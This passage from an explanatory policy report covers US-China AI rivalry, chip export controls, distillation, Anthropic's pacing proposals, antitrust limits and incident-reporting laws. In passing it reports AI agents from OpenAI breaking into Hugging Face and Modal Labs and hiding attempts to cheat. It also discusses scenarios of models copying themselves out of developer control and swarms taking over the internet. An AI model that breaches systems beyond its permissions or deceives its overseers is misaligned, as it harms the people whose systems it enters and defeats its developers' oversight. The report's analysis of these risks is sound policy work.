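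On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. AsiaOne reports that the new measures also cover chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Rented chips arguably give Washington better leverage than exported ones, since a data centre's owner can monitor how customers use the chips and cut them off, while nobody can recall a chip already in China. But a Chinese company that has lost access twice in a year has good reason to prefer a slower domestic chip.

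Bessent said after the summit that China had ordered few H200s because it was building its own chips, though he thought it was "probably many years behind". Chinese-made AI chips already made up more than 41% of shipments in China's market in 2025, according to Fudan University. The export controls provide the most leverage in a negotiation while China still needs foreign chips, but they also give it a strong incentive to replace those chips with its own.

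Chip controls can also both lower and raise the risk. With fewer chips, China trains fewer large models, and a more secure lead might make Washington more willing to pause. But the experiment found that people who fall behind take more chances, and in Roussel's model a cautious leader tempts a follower to race. To work as a bargaining tool, the controls would need published terms for lifting them, such as allowing a set number of chips in exchange for a limit that both sides can check. Washington has so far tied the controls to its own security and industrial aims, so Beijing has no reason to think that accepting limits on AI would end them.

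### The distillation dispute

American officials believe that Chinese developers get around the shortage of chips by training on the outputs of American models. In the spring of 2026 a White House memorandum accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to do this, according to Fudan University. On 8 September three US security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, The Next Web reported. Twelve days later the American and Chinese governments met in New York to discuss AI safety.

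Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. Reuters quoted an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

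The case for limits depends partly on how much Chinese progress comes from copying American models through distillation. If it comes mainly from copying, a pause in the United States would soon slow China too, because there would be no better models to copy. Officials who blame distillation for China's progress therefore weaken their own warning that China would race ahead if America stopped. If copying is only one factor, the warning is stronger, but closing off American models would do less to slow China.

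American companies can block suspicious accounts, and Washington could in principle trade easier access for Chinese commitments. But the dispute over distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, makes joint safety work harder. An evaluator who sends a model a hundred thousand difficult questions and keeps the answers collects much the same material as someone who wants to distil it. A company that suspects Chinese laboratories of theft will hesitate to let a Chinese government institute do this, even if the institute means well. China can take the accusations as a sign that Washington objects to China catching up, whatever method it uses.

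### Is a lead the best protection?

Bessent says American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He has also said that China talks to the United States about AI because "we are in the lead".

The argument for staying ahead has some merit. The side with the strongest model can find flaws in its own software before an attacker does, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos. A country six months ahead of its rival can also spend three months on safety and still be in front. And people who distrust the Chinese government's aims have reason to care which country develops the technology first, even if it is equally dangerous in either country's hands.

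The American lead over China may be too small to allow a pause. In March 2026, the best American model scored only 2.7% higher than the best Chinese one on a popular ranking, according to Stanford University figures cited by Fudan University. In January, Demis Hassabis had estimated that leading Chinese models were months behind. The March figure is out of date because Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since come out, but a lead of months would disappear quickly if the leader paused.

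Critics also argue that the race itself creates much of the danger. Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions that motivate racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. A state about to lose would then have strong reason to attack before its rival finishes, and the leader would have strong reason to rush ahead despite safety problems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If they are right, A is closer to B in RAND's formula, and a smaller risk is enough to justify restraint.

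The argument for keeping a lead in AI is fairly convincing when the danger is a rival's cyberattacks, since the defender benefits from having the better model. But a lead offers little protection against loss of control, which can begin in the leader's own laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic were both leading developers, yet the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, and most of the attacks in the British test came from an Anthropic model.

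A government could accept both arguments by keeping its lead and using it to slow down when tests go badly. It would have to decide in advance which results would make it stop and how much of its lead it would give up. Washington has not published either, so Beijing cannot tell whether Washington would use its lead to allow for caution or intends to extend it for as long as it can.

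## How does competition between companies affect coordination?

A company that slows down alone can lose customers and staff to its rivals, while most of the safety benefit goes to other people. The leading American developers say they would accept a common rule on the pace of development, but they have done only a little on their own. A private agreement between them might break competition law, and it would not bind Chinese developers.

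### The price of slowing down alone

Suppose five companies each contribute two percentage points to a 10% chance of catastrophe. If one company halves its share, it bears the whole cost and the total falls to 9%, whereas if all five do, the total falls to 5%. The cost to each company also depends on whether its rivals slow down too. A company that expects a new model to bring in an extra $100 million a week gives up $600 million by delaying it for six weeks, and customers who switch to a rival may never come back. If every company waits, customers have nothing better to switch to, and much of the revenue is delayed rather than lost.

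Open-weight models weaken that last point, because an impatient customer can download one for free. The industry is split over them. Shortly before the July letter on pacing, other companies and developers backed an open letter defending open models, which Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic replied that it had never advocated banning open weights, but it called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (Willison, 2026).

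The effect on staff is less clear. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Amodei says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. But Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, quit the industry in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A company can evidently lose people by going too fast, though many researchers will still want to work at whichever company has the best model.

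In November 2026, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on better models. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, as Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* points out. So the company accepted on its own roughly a sixth to a quarter of the delay it would accept if its rivals had to wait too.

Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Investors did not seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading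 that day, but a company in the lead can be more cautious than one that is behind. OpenAI had paused some of its own training in the summer, after its agents hacked Hugging Face.

### What company safety policies leave out

Developers publish safety policies that specify which capabilities will make them add safeguards or hold back a model. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, examines the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which contain clear triggers for action inside each company and name who decides. But the policies barely cover dangers that fall between categories, such as a cyberattack that disables the safety controls of a biology laboratory, or a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself. The companies share no vocabulary for such events and have no agreed way to raise the alarm, and none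 knows how the others would react.

Mengesha found one mechanism that responds to rivals, and it loosens the rules. Anthropic has said that it may lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. This makes commercial sense, but it lets the least careful company influence other companies' standards.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. For a scenario where agents escape from a test, a cloud company might promise to suspend the agents' accounts within an hour, and the developer might promise to hand over its logs within six. The authority would look for gaps, such as two organizations each expecting the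 other to call first. Companies might post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own triggers were met.

Companies can file plans they don't intend to follow, a weakness Mengesha admits. Regular exercises would expose some of this. Companies also like to keep their plans vague, because a precise trigger limits what they can do under pressure. The paper bases its argument on a few policies rather than a systematic survey, but the missing links it describes are easy to confirm from the summer's incidents. Mengesha considers a global registry unrealistic while governments distrust one another. National registries, or one shared by the United States and Britain, could use compatible formats and join up later.

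### What companies keep secret

Foreign governments also need to know how fast the danger is growing. On 5 November 2026 METR, an independent American evaluator, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could speed up other developers' work.

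That reason is plausible, because a table of the research tasks that AI now does well would show rivals where to invest. It would also help the British or Japanese government judge how long it has to prepare. If models improve twice as fast, a capability that officials expected in two years arrives in one, and a compute threshold in a treaty may need revising sooner.

METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so a government that relied on it would have planned for slower progress. US allies can at least ask the US government or Anthropic for more information, but China has no comparable way to get it and might take the redactions as a sign that American companies are further ahead than they admit.

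For most purposes, other governments need to know how quickly capabilities are growing, what has gone wrong and whether an unreleased model is dangerous, not how the model was trained or what its weights are. METR's estimate suggests that an evaluator can publish something useful while keeping the underlying evidence confidential, if foreign governments trust the evaluator.

### The attempts to slow down together

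In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to use those tools yet.

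According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By early counts, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed. These shares are small, but the list included unusually senior people.

Amodei went further on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and called for slower progress straight away. The essay gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up AI research, and the Hugging Face breach showed what badly aligned agents would do. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. The plan had three steps:

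1. Companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the call. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger.

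The November essay outlined an American law based on the idea. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, host embedded evaluators, and wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one. The government could block risky training. Amodei still considers a general pause "infeasible and undesirable".

International cooperation became less prominent with each text. It was the main request in July, the last of three steps in September and a small part of the plan in November. The November text welcomed the US-China incident channel and supported keeping export controls. Anthropic also argues in a policy paper that democracies must lead in AI. Chinese critics called the curbs proposed in September "hostile" and "groundless", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'*, 2026). In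 *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never explains how a small lead in models would become military domination.

How long a slowdown has to last matters more than the wording. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and wants a pause followed by a serious attempt at a deal with China. Even Amodei's figure is longer than that lead, which Scher and colleagues estimated at about six months. As Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers that Washington has other ways to hold China back, including three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. The domestic plan therefore depends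 heavily on export controls working.

### Is it regulatory capture?

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Large companies can gain from costly rules. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of sales for a company with sales of $50 billion, but 10% for one with sales of $500 million. Restrictions on Chinese rivals and on distillation would also help Anthropic.

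Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the AI industry cannot police itself. Anthropic was winning the race when it called for a slower one, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

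The November plan partly addresses Karpf's criticism, because it would make evaluators compulsory. It also includes provisions that a company seeking protection would probably leave out. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he wants people to be able to sue a company for harm it causes even if it complied with the rules. Sacks's charge fits the provisions on China better than the rest. Whatever the motive, a rule that applies only above a high threshold of computing or revenue would spare most small companies.

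### The antitrust problem

American competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell, and a joint promise to develop better models more slowly can look like such an agreement. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. The subscribers will have to show more than similar opinions, because companies can lawfully reach the same decision independently.

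A good motive may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors could not justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission set a useful precedent in 2014, when they said that companies that share information about cyber threats in a properly designed way are unlikely to face antitrust trouble.

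This kind of guidance would work well for incident reports and testing methods, but it would help much less with a joint delay because it cannot stop customers from suing. Congress could grant an exemption, or impose the delay itself so that companies would not need to agree to it. Even then, an agreement that included companies from the EU and China might need approval in several places, because both have their own competition laws.

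### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. On 3 December Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

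The Accord gives companies a common timetable, which reduces the disadvantage of acting first. Government involvement probably also lowers the antitrust risk, though official encouragement does not by itself make an agreement between competitors legal. But all six companies are American, and the commitments that Reuters described concern their internal organisation. Other countries would benefit from better-run laboratories, but they would not learn what the auditors find.

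### Incident reports that the law requires

Some developers already have a legal duty to report serious incidents, which could supply other governments with information:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who receives reports | State emergency services office | New office in the state's financial regulator | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
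| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The deadlines differ, but a company could meet them all by preparing one report for the strictest. The definitions of what must be reported are harder to reconcile. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) called the summer's incidents a "warning shot". Yet California's law might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. Most of its definition covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. The agents hid attempts to cheat, so the breach could count as a case of a model deceiving its developer. But it would also have to show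 a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether it did.

Reports also have to reach the right country. Suppose an AI agent being tested in San Francisco breaks into a hospital's computers in Osaka. California's emergency office may pass a report to the federal government, but the law doesn't list any foreign recipients, so Japan would depend on Washington to forward it. The EU comes closer to international reporting, because one office receives reports on behalf of 27 countries. A duty to notify any country where an agent has entered a computer would solve much of this problem, and the same form could be sent through the US-China channel.

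### A sharing centre for AI security

Companies can often warn each other about threats faster than regulators can warn them. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields what would most improve AI security. Trusted systems for sharing threats and incidents ranked second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security services, but this conflict of interest matters less for the findings on information sharing than for their advice to pay for more audits and testing.

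In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House proposed a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, through which companies could share warnings of attacks. Banks have had one since 1999. A member that spots an attack sends the centre the network addresses involved and the method of entry. The staff can remove the member's name, mark how widely the warning may be shared, and send it to other members. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents had broken into Modal Labs as well as Hugging Face. If Modal Labs and Hugging Face had both reported what they saw to such a centre, its staff might have connected the two intrusions and asked OpenAI about them.

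Companies are more willing to report attacks on themselves than attacks by their own models, because attacks by their models can bring lawsuits and frighten customers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement in 2025 under which members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Rivals can therefore cooperate on a narrow subject, but members decide what to reveal. A government-run centre could add legal protection for those who report, but it might also put off foreign companies, which would be disclosing their weaknesses to another state's agency.

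### What private agreements can do without Chinese companies

Private agreements on security lose little if Chinese developers don't take part. An American company that learns of a new attack from a rival is safer even if no Chinese company shares what it knows. A shared format for incident reports is also useful before everyone adopts it.

Waiting before using new models in research could erode a country's lead. Suppose American companies are six months ahead of Chinese developers, train two new generations of models a year and wait 75 days each time before using them in research. If each wait delays progress by the full 75 days, the lead disappears in about 15 months. If older models can do most of the research in the meantime and each wait delays progress by only 25 days, the lead lasts for more than three and a half years. Both estimates assume that Chinese developers keep up their present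 speed, which they might not if they rely heavily on distillation.

Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments before. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul summit commitments in 2024, and 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic set that December. American and Chinese companies could therefore adopt similar rules without signing a joint agreement. But an American company that gave up weeks of progress because a Chinese rival promised to wait would want to verify that the rival was waiting too, and neither government is likely to let a foreign competitor inspect its country's laboratories.
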